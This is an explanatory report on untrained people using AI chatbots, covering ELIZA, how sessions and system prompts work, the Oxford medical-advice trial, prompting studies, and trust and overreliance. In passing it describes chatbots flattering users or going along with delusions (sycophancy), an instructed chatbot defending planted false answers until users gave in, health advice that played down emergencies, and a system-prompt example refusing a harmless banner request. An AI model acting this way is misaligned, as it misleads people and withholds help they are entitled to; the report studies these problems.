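# Untrained people using powerful AI chatbots: what happens, what can go wrong, and how interfaces, access rules and live monitoring change it

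## Chat boxes, untrained users and powerful models

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and can draft a letter, explain a blood test or write working software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. Until late 2022, few people outside research groups and software companies had used one. Now anyone with a phone can, and most who do are untrained users. An untrained user has had no training in how chatbots work, but may know a lot or a little about the subject they ask about.

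### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots long before the programs worked well. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program called ELIZA. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the method in full. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, split the sentence according to a template for that keyword, and rearranged the pieces into a question. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", drop the opening words and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

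ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the therapist is ignorant of boats. He argued that users themselves supplied whatever knowledge or insight they found in ELIZA.

According to IEEE Spectrum, students and colleagues who tried ELIZA in Weizenbaum's office began telling it about problems in their lives, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that the program understood nothing. This contradicted the opening of his paper, which said that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains how it works. His secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA over many months, insisted he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum reported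 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw a danger in "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

These are anecdotes from Weizenbaum, who built the program. The one about the secretary is also weaker evidence than people tend to think, since she could have wanted privacy at the keyboard without believing that the machine understood her. Still, the anecdotes are some evidence against trying to solve the problem by telling people how chatbots work, because Weizenbaum told his users and saw little effect.

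OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CTV News noted that it was the company's first consumer product, seven years after its founding. Earlier language models had mostly reached developers, who wrote code to use them, whereas people could use ChatGPT by typing a question into a text box. A summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), says ChatGPT had a million users after five days and, by an estimate from the bank UBS, about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

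ChatGPT's user base has kept growing. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million in early 2026. It passed one billion in August and cited 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The latest figures, which OpenAI gave at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, are again more than 1.2 billion weekly users, with over 100 million people paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If everyone who pays is also active each week, roughly eleven in twelve weekly users pay nothing.

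These counts all come from OpenAI. They leave out people who use only other chatbots, and they do not separate trained users from untrained ones. Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, told a journalist that early use was mostly writing and coding help and that users had moved into finance and health over the past year, The Free Press Journal reported. A wrong answer about health or finances can do more harm than a badly written cover letter.

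### What happens in a session

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot, made of alternating messages. It looks like texting on the screen, but the model receives much more text than the user typed.

Suppose a man opens a new chat, writes that he has had a rash on his arm for three days, and asks what it is. The provider's software has already placed a block of instructions, called the system prompt, before his message. He normally does not see it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in Claude's apps begins with one. It supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes one core version for each current model, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is on.

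Such instructions can shape a reply in detail. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the system prompts for two successive Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt included a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. In the example, Claude declines because that is the video-game character Sonic, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the parent's request and got the axolotl. A real parent would have no way to tell where the refusal or the axolotl came from.

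Other changes matter more for untrained users. The newer prompt called for short disclaimers and caveats, so a hidden instruction now controls how much warning the man with the rash will read. According to a machine-written summary that Willison published, the revision also dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking. Providers also use system prompts for safety. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt than with no system prompt.

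The model then produces its reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Many current models first produce intermediate working, which the interface hides or condenses. Nothing in this procedure requires the reply to be true. A false sentence is as fluent as a true one and appears in the same typeface at the same speed. The same question may also get a different answer on another day.

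If the man writes back that the rash itches, the software sends the model everything again: the system prompt, his first message, the first reply and the new message. The model does not change during the conversation, so the continuity he experiences comes from this growing transcript. He can scroll through his part of the transcript, but he does not see the software resend it. A mistake in the first reply, or a detail he got wrong at the start, therefore stays in the text the model uses for every later reply. When a conversation becomes very long, the software may cut or condense the oldest parts.

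Memory carries information from one session to another. *Memory in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, lists past chats, saved details, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete. Deleting a chat may not delete a separate memory that came from it. So the model may receive the man's question together with something he wrote in March about a new medicine, and he may not notice.

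The last part is tools, which the model uses by writing commands, such as a search query, code to run or an instruction to open a web page. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. The user typically sees a short label and perhaps some links. Willison pointed out that the system prompts Anthropic publishes don't include the descriptions that tell the model which tools it has.

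Tools can also change things in the world. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt from the user. Mediasat reported that a dot can watch connected email and calendars, browse on its own remote computer, sign in to websites with stored passwords if the user permits it, and make payments if the user confirms each one. That confirmation is an approval prompt, a request that the user agree to an action before the model carries it out. Question and answer describes a session with dots less well, because much of the activity happens while nobody is looking at the chat.

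### What an untrained user may not know

Users may not know the subject, how models fail, or what the system can do on their behalf. A person can know one of these without knowing the others, so a single scale from novice to expert is too simple for ranking users.

A doctor who has never used a chatbot might ask one about a drug interaction. She would probably catch a dangerous dose in the reply, but she may not know that a model can invent a journal article, complete with plausible authors. She is an untrained user despite her medical degree. The man with the rash might be a programmer who builds software on language models. He knows about invented references, but he does not know whether his rash is trivial or, which is easier to overlook, what to mention. A doctor would ask about fever and new medicines, but he types only that he has had a rash on his arm for three days, and the model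 bases its answer on that.

Neither the doctor nor the programmer necessarily knows what the chatbot can access. The doctor may have connected her email months ago and forgotten. The programmer may understand agents in general but not know that the one on his phone gained the ability to make payments last week. Knowledge of what a particular agent can do goes out of date fastest. Dots, for example, gained sign-ins and payments within about three months of their introduction.

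The distinction also matters for choosing remedies. A label saying that chatbots make mistakes might help the doctor, but the programmer already knows that and needs someone to ask him about fever.

### Routes to harm

The most common harm is a poor result, where the user ends up worse off than with a search engine, a friend or no help at all. The model may give a wrong answer, which does damage if the user accepts it, a problem called overreliance. Or the model may be capable of the right answer, but the user doesn't get it because the question left something out, or misses it among several other suggestions. To separate these cases, researchers compare two scores. The model-alone score measures how well the model does when it receives the full task directly, and the with-user score measures how well people do on the same task when they use the model through a chat box. An Oxford study of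 medical advice measured both. A high model-alone score, the kind that appears in product announcements, does not by itself show how well users will do.

A chatbot can also influence its user. It may shift their political opinions, become a substitute for human company, or go along with an increasingly delusional belief. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, contributes both to this influence and to poor results. Influence is hard to study because the user may be satisfied. Unlike someone given a wrong diagnosis, who may later discover the error, a person whose views have drifted over many conversations may not see a problem to report.

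A model may also help a user harm other people, for example by making a weapon or breaking into a network. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model, compared with the same person using other sources, so a recipe that anyone can find in a library adds little. Here, missing subject knowledge reduces the danger, because a novice may not know what to ask or be able to tell a good protocol from a bad one. An interface that draws the right details out of the man with the rash might therefore do the same for someone who intends harm.

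Finally, users may let the model act without understanding the action. They may approve a purchase, the deletion of a folder or a message to everyone in their address book just because a confirmation box appeared. This can happen even when nobody has bad intentions and the model has said nothing false.

Providers can respond by redesigning the interface, limiting who may use what, or monitoring sessions while they run. Tiered access gives users different models or safeguards according to who they are. It sometimes relies on age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is a minor. Monitoring usually relies on a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A false positive is a harmless message or session that the monitor flags as harmful. With 1.2 billion weekly users, even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one user in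 ten thousand would flag 120,000 people.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to use a search engine or their usual methods, so that a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the chatbot. They provide the best evidence in this field for claims about cause, but they are less realistic than everyday use. Participants work through a scenario that somebody else wrote, often for a fee and within an hour, and in medical studies they don't have the symptoms they ask about. Experiments also test the models available at the time, and newer ones are usually out by publication. How much this matters depends on what went wrong. A better model fixes wrong answers, but it may do little for a user who leaves out a symptom such as a fever, unless it prompts the user for more detail.

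Surveys reach more people and are the natural way to learn what users believe or feel about a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about cause. If heavy users are lonelier, a survey alone cannot establish whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people turned to it for company. People are also bad at recalling how much they use anything.

Records of real conversations don't depend on a script or on people's faulty memory, and they can cover millions of sessions. But they end when the user closes the window. A researcher reading the log of the rash conversation could not tell whether the man saw a doctor or what the rash turned out to be. Providers hold most of these records and choose what to release.

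Case reports and court records show what eventually happened to a person, sometimes with the full transcript. Rare, severe harms tend to appear there first, but these sources don't show how common those harms are. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, some will have a crisis in any given week whatever the chatbot does, so a terrible case after months of chatting is a reason to investigate but seldom establishes the cause. A legal complaint is also only one side's version until a court has tested it.

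In outside tests, researchers pose as users, send prepared messages, and record the replies. They do not need the provider's cooperation, and others can repeat the test, although the provider may have changed the model or the system prompt in the meantime. Such a test can establish that a product will give a thirteen-year-old's account advice it should not give, but finding out how many thirteen-year-olds ask for that advice would require the provider's logs.

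## Experiments on how well untrained people do with a chatbot's help

The experiment that compares model-alone and with-user scores most directly is the Oxford study of medical advice.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps ordinary people work out what might be wrong with them and where to go for help. They collected data from 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

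Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also describe the patient's habits, diet and medical history, much of it irrelevant, so participants had to decide what mattered.

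The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

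Everyone answered two questions. The first asked which healthcare service they needed, with five options from self-care to an ambulance. An answer was right if it matched the doctors' choice. The second asked them to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant. An answer was right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Wrong guesses were not penalized, and the scoring software allowed for misspellings.

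When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, that ratio means a little under half of the control group did. The paper's abstract says only that chatbot users did "no better than the control group", which understates how much worse they did on this question.

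The researchers found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group in choosing the right care. About 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone got 56.3% right on average, which was much worse than they did at naming conditions.

| Model | Alone, names a relevant condition | In conversation with a user, mentions one | Alone, picks the right care |
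|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ identified relevant conditions least often when tested alone, but mentioned one most often in conversations with users. The margins of error for the conversation results overlap, so this ordering may be due to chance. Still, someone choosing a medical chatbot by how well it scored alone would have had little reason to expect this result.

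### Where the right answer goes missing

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 sessions. In conversation with users, it would mention a relevant condition in about 66, and fewer than 35 of the users' final answers would include one. So in roughly 29 sessions, the model didn't mention a condition it could have named from the full scenario, and in at least 31 more, it mentioned one that the user left out of the final answer.

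Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what was going wrong in what users told the models. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user in the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

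The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributed about half of the mistakes to user error. The nearest figure in the paper is the 16 incomplete first messages, and "user error" seems a harsh name for them. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, but doctors ask for the missing details, and most people would blame a doctor who never asked where it hurt.

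A small experiment in law suggests why people leave important details out of their requests. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates each had two minutes to read the facts of a real Chinese civil case, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important to the dispute, while the eight students without legal training included 68.1% in messages that were nearly as long. No chatbot had replied yet, so the difference came entirely from the writers. The sample was very small, and law students may remember cases better, but the result fits the explanation that people who don't know a subject can't tell which details matter.

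The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, the model told a participant in a British study to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The example that got the most attention involved two people with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario, both using GPT-4o. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to the paper, only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important clue to this condition. The bad advice is still hard to defend, because the other person had reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the model could have asked how the headache started. Newsmax's *Study*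 (2026) left out the sudden onset. In its account, the two described the same symptoms, except that one wrote "worst headache ever" and the other only "terrible", which makes the model look as if it reacted to an adjective.

Users had trouble picking the right suggestion from the chatbot's answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per session, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' judgement added very little.

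Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, one of them remarking that "the AI seemed pretty confident". They probably had little else to go on, because a chatbot can suggest indigestion or gallstones in the same calm tone, and people who need to ask probably can't tell which one fits. Others did better. One person given the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

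### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Companies often support claims about a model's medical ability with exam results. To check whether such results would have predicted how users did in the trial, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed. They scored higher on the exam questions than their users did in the trial in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. A model's exam score on a condition was almost no help in predicting how well users would do with that condition. Noise may partly explain this, since the set had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, but it can't explain why the users' scores were so much lower.

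Most of these users ran into trouble when selecting the relevant symptoms and putting them into words. In an exam question, somebody has already done this, and the model only has to choose from a list of answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". A company that uses exam scores to justify releasing a medical chatbot is implicitly claiming that the model can handle that stage, which the exam never tested.

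A cheaper alternative to recruiting people is to have another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this too. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, and let it consult each of the three models. It made a poor substitute for the participants:

- The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, well above the human results.
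- Real people disagreed with each other, but the simulated patients were nearly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.
- On naming conditions, the simulations did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. On the choice of care they did so only weakly. For GPT-4o, a scenario that was ten percentage points easier for simulated patients was about three points easier for real ones.

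The likely reason is that a model told to act ignorant still writes clear messages and keeps track of what the other model says. Even so, the simulated patients named the right conditions much less often than the models did alone (94.9%). Some right answers therefore seem to get lost in conversation even when no human is involved, so the people in the trial shouldn't be blamed for all of the loss.

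Outside medicine, too, a model's exam scores are a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, into conversations. Participants discussed each question with one of two models before answering. Over 7,336 conversations, the accuracy of the models working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. These participants had the question in writing, so they had much less to leave out than someone describing symptoms.

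Chang and colleagues are more hopeful about simulated users. They trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, which improved its estimates for questions it had not seen, raising the correlation by more than 20 points. Simulated users may become useful for cheap early testing, but somebody has to collect conversations with real people first.

### How far the Oxford result carries

Participants in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 for playing a patient, and real patients might do better or worse than they did. Someone in real pain would probably try harder, and could answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the spot. But participants were given a clear written account of their symptoms, which a sick person has to put together alone, perhaps while frightened. The scenarios covered only common conditions, and the results might differ for rare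 ones.

The gap between the models alone (94.9%) and people using them (34.5%) calls for more caution than the comparison with the control group. Bean and colleagues registered the human part of the trial in advance but added the model-alone tests afterwards to help explain their results. The scoring rule also favors long lists, since one match is enough and wrong guesses aren't penalized. People named 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for every relevant condition can easily list more, so some of the gap may come from the length of the lists. The question about care avoids this problem because everyone had to choose one of five options. The gap on that question was much smaller, about 56% against 43%, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

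The finding that chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group is more reliable, because both groups answered under the same rule. But it is dated, since relatively few participants in 2024 would have seen an AI-written summary above their search results. A control group recruited today might get chatbot-like answers without opening a chatbot, so the distinction between using a chatbot and using a search engine is less clear than it was.

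All three models are also old by now. The researchers expect newer ones to score better on medical tests, but don't claim to know whether people using them would do better too.

### Newer models and more knowledgeable users

A GP who co-wrote the study answered this objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, saying that tests of newer models on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, suggest that the same problems remain. Two such tests give this reply some support. One of them, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found that newer models were no better overall at advising where to seek care.

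The other test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. The feature gives members of the public guidance on their health, including how urgently to see a clinician. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also changed when friends or family played the symptoms down, mostly towards less urgent care. The estimated effect was large but very imprecise (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). A worried person who writes "my husband says it's nothing" may be passing on this kind of reassurance.

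Neither test involved real users, so they can't show whether the gap between model-alone and with-user scores has changed. They do make it less likely that newer models have solved the care question through medical knowledge alone. The 2024 models already scored close to the maximum on naming conditions when they worked alone, so more medical knowledge could help users only a little. Improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example if the model asked about missing symptoms and stated clearly which explanation was most likely.

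*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), one of the few recent trials with people asking about their own health, points in that direction. It covered 802 US adults who used a chatbot in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got an assistant that followed a fixed routine of gathering background and building a list of questions for the doctor. Others got a plain chatbot on the same model. The structured assistant did better on several measures, including how well its replies fitted the patient's circumstances. Google ran the trial on its own app. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show that either version works better than a search engine or a notepad. Clinicians' and participants' ratings weren't significantly correlated, which is a reason not to take users' satisfaction as proof of good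 advice.

In biology, newer models do seem to help beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with frontier models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight sets of tasks. Unlike in the Oxford trial, people gained from having the chatbot, but as in that trial, the models often did better on their own. It is uncertain whether the same now holds for medical advice to the public, and repeating the Oxford trial with current models would provide the most useful evidence. Newsmax reported that the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

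Some of the gap might close if users knew more about the subject. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students presumably knew what counts as a finding and could recognise a plausible diagnosis, but needed the model to name this disease.

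But subject knowledge isn't enough when there is no time for a conversation. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios all of them chose a wrong answer. Their members talked less to each other and kept stopping to read the model's output. Observers suspected that badly worded prompts and overreliance were to blame, although nobody measured the prompts. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which practising doctors with a model only marginally outperformed those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

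### What novices do when they instruct a model

Before the Oxford trial, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied people without AI training as they tried to write instructions that would make a model talk a cook through a recipe. The participants worked by trial and error and rarely tested a change on more than one example. They tended to assume an instruction would always work if it had worked once, and to drop it if it had failed once. They also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would. That was badly wrong for the models of the time but is less wrong now, so the paper is more useful as history than as a description of current chatbots. People may well still judge a model by one attempt, because a chat box still shows only one reply at a time.

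A later experiment tested instruction-writing separately from the other things that can go wrong. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, recruited 120 students from three US institutions who had finished one introductory programming course. Each student had to get a model to write working programs for eight problems like those in that course.

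The students saw examples of the program's inputs and expected outputs, with no written description of the problem, and had to explain the rule in their own words. The software then tested the model's code and showed them whether it worked, so they didn't need to find the mistakes themselves. If the code failed, they could rewrite the prompt. They still struggled to describe the task and to fix descriptions that had failed.

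Nguyen and colleagues withheld the written description for a good reason. In an earlier study that gave expert-written descriptions to children and teenagers aged 10 to 17, 32% of their prompts were word-for-word copies of the descriptions. A test like that mostly measures how well the model handles an expert's prompt, and medical exam questions have the same weakness.

Outside the laboratory, beginners would also have to check the code. Another earlier study followed 19 students who spent a week building the game Minesweeper with a coding assistant, and many of them accepted code that was wrong. So the 120 students had an easier task than a complete beginner would have at home. Faulty code is also easier to notice than some medical errors, because a program fails visibly when someone runs it, while a wrong guess about a rash might go unnoticed for weeks.

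### Whether training helps

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2024) report a randomised experiment with 30 novices. One group learned to state requirements, which meant telling the model clearly and completely what the result must do. The other had conventional prompt-writing training, which teaches tricks of wording. The first group improved by 20% and the second by 1%. The sample was small, but the large difference suggests that what users tell a model matters more than how they phrase it.

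A shorter course, tested on 55 engineering students, had a less convincing result. Some took a 45-minute lesson on specifying computing tasks for a model, with guided practice, while the others did an ordinary programming exercise of the same length. Test scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the first group and 1.1 in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial may have been too small to confirm a real effect. The first group's confidence clearly rose, by 35.4 points compared with 21.9 in the second. A lesson that raises confidence more reliably than skill could backfire if it makes people check the model's answers less.

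General familiarity with AI may not make much difference either. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), people who knew more about AI did not differ significantly in how much they interacted with the model or how they reasoned with it. People who knew more about the subject also didn't have longer or more complex conversations. Many participants used the model simply to get answers and saw little need to question it. This is understandable when the first answer looks good enough, and it may be hard to change through training.

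Even the better kind of training has a limit, because the tasks in these trials had goals that the learner could know. A student who knows what a program should do can learn to spell it out, but a course on requirements can't teach the man with the rash that fever is relevant. He could learn to write down everything he has noticed, including things that seem unimportant, and to ask the chatbot what other information would help. This would probably improve his results, but these trials didn't test it. Short trials also can't show whether months of ordinary practice improve people's results. Conversation records are better suited to that question.

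### Suggestions within a fixed job

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) seems to contradict much of this. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newcomers and less skilled agents gained most, while the best and most experienced worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. The company didn't assign the tool at random, so the evidence for cause is weaker than in the Oxford trial. But agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

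The agents had far less to do than someone facing an open chat box. The assistant read their conversation with the customer and suggested what to write next, so they didn't need to compose a prompt or decide which details to include. If the customer had left something out, the assistant could suggest a question to ask. This avoids much of what went wrong when the Oxford participants gave the chatbot information.

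The chatbot's output was also easier for the agents to use. They could send, change or ignore a suggested reply, whereas a list of possible illnesses leaves the user to work out what to do. The agents also knew at least a little about the company's products, saw similar problems every day, and usually heard from the customer soon after a bad suggestion. Participants in the Oxford trial made one decision about an unfamiliar problem and never learned whether it was right.

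The assistant also drew on past conversations from the same kind of job, including those of the company's best agents, so a new agent could adopt the habits of an experienced colleague without knowing what to ask for. The gains among newcomers suggest that inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the Oxford result, and that much depends on how a tool divides the work between itself and the user.

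A public medical chatbot might not get the same gains by offering ready-made replies, because in customer support a paid agent stood between the customer and the model. The closest medical equivalent would be software that monitors a telephone helpline nurse's calls and suggests the next question. The nurse might then ask the caller with the rash about fever, but this setup would require a nurse on every call.

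## Surveys and experiments on trust, persuasion and attachment

People who can't check a chatbot's answer, like many in the Oxford trial, have to judge it by what they believe about its source. If that belief is wrong, they may accept a bad answer or reject a good one.

### What people expect from a chatbot

Many young people now take personal problems to chatbots, though estimates of how many depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys from 2025. In one, by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, nearly a third of teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". In the other, *Singles in America*, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, nearly half of single people under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice,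 though they may want such advice more than other young adults do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer use AI for personal support, at 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults. A serious conversation could be about politics or a career, which may explain some of the difference.

People seem to want different things from a chatbot than from a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on, then rate how important several kinds of support would be. Some rated support from someone close to them, and the others rated support from an AI. People valued understanding and reassurance much more from a person, but the researchers found no significant difference for practical advice and new perspectives. So people say they go to a chatbot for information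 and don't particularly ask it for comfort.

Users may also expect a chatbot to be impartial. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described a chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were taught both how to use an AI writing assistant and how it works accepted a higher share of its flawed suggestions than people who were taught only how to use it. The 48 participants knew little about such assistants, and half were assigned to each training video. After watching, they wrote a cover letter with an assistant that proposed the next sentence, and the researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the proposals. The researchers expected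 the group with the fuller explanation to catch more of these mistakes. That group did understand the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors.

Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding made people overconfident. The sample is too small to be reliable, and their eight-person pilot had found the opposite, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the group given the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the other group. Still, Weizenbaum's explanations of ELIZA also had little effect. The experiment compared two groups of beginners, so it can't show how people with long experience would have done.

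### Accepting false answers

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. People may copy an answer from a chatbot they distrust because a deadline is close, or check one from a chatbot they trust a good deal. Professional training doesn't always prevent overreliance. In one of their examples, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a model had invented.

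*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how people behave when they overrely on a chatbot. The study gave 77 people a chatbot running on GPT-4 with false information planted in its answers. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The summary task had 11 planted errors and the trip task had 20. In the ranking task, the chatbot defended a wrong order with plausible reasons, such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.

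The researchers measured how much of the false information survived in people's final answers. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress, copy and paste, and software grouped similar stretches of activity, each between 10 and 60 seconds long. Liu and colleagues then looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance, and describe five patterns:

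- When planning the trip, people who overrelied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. People who overrelied less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the result.
- Some people began the summary or the trip by reading the task slowly before they used the chatbot. This never appeared among those who overrelied heavily.
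- In the ranking task, some people went back to the chatbot's answer for each item. Others read it once and then ranked the items on their own, and they did better.
- When summarising, people who overrelied scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long block. The more careful ones clicked on particular words and changed them.
- Nine people in the ranking task paused, wrote and deleted messages, questioned the chatbot, and then accepted its false answer anyway.

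The nine who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong. Their follow-up questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", which was the right objection. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". These people checked the answer by asking the same chatbot, although a search engine was available in the same window, and Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to defend its mistakes. Ordinary models are less likely to do that, but they still aren't a good check on themselves, since they sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

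Careful people may be the ones who read the task first, so none of this shows that reading it first protects people. The researchers also gave participants 15 minutes per task, told them to use the chatbot and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take the work seriously. Under those conditions, pasting a paragraph is a fairly sensible way to finish on time. The software found 154 groups of similar behaviour. Of these, 18 passed the researchers' checks and were clearly linked to high or low overreliance, but the researchers don't think they have enough data yet to predict overreliance from someone's behaviour.

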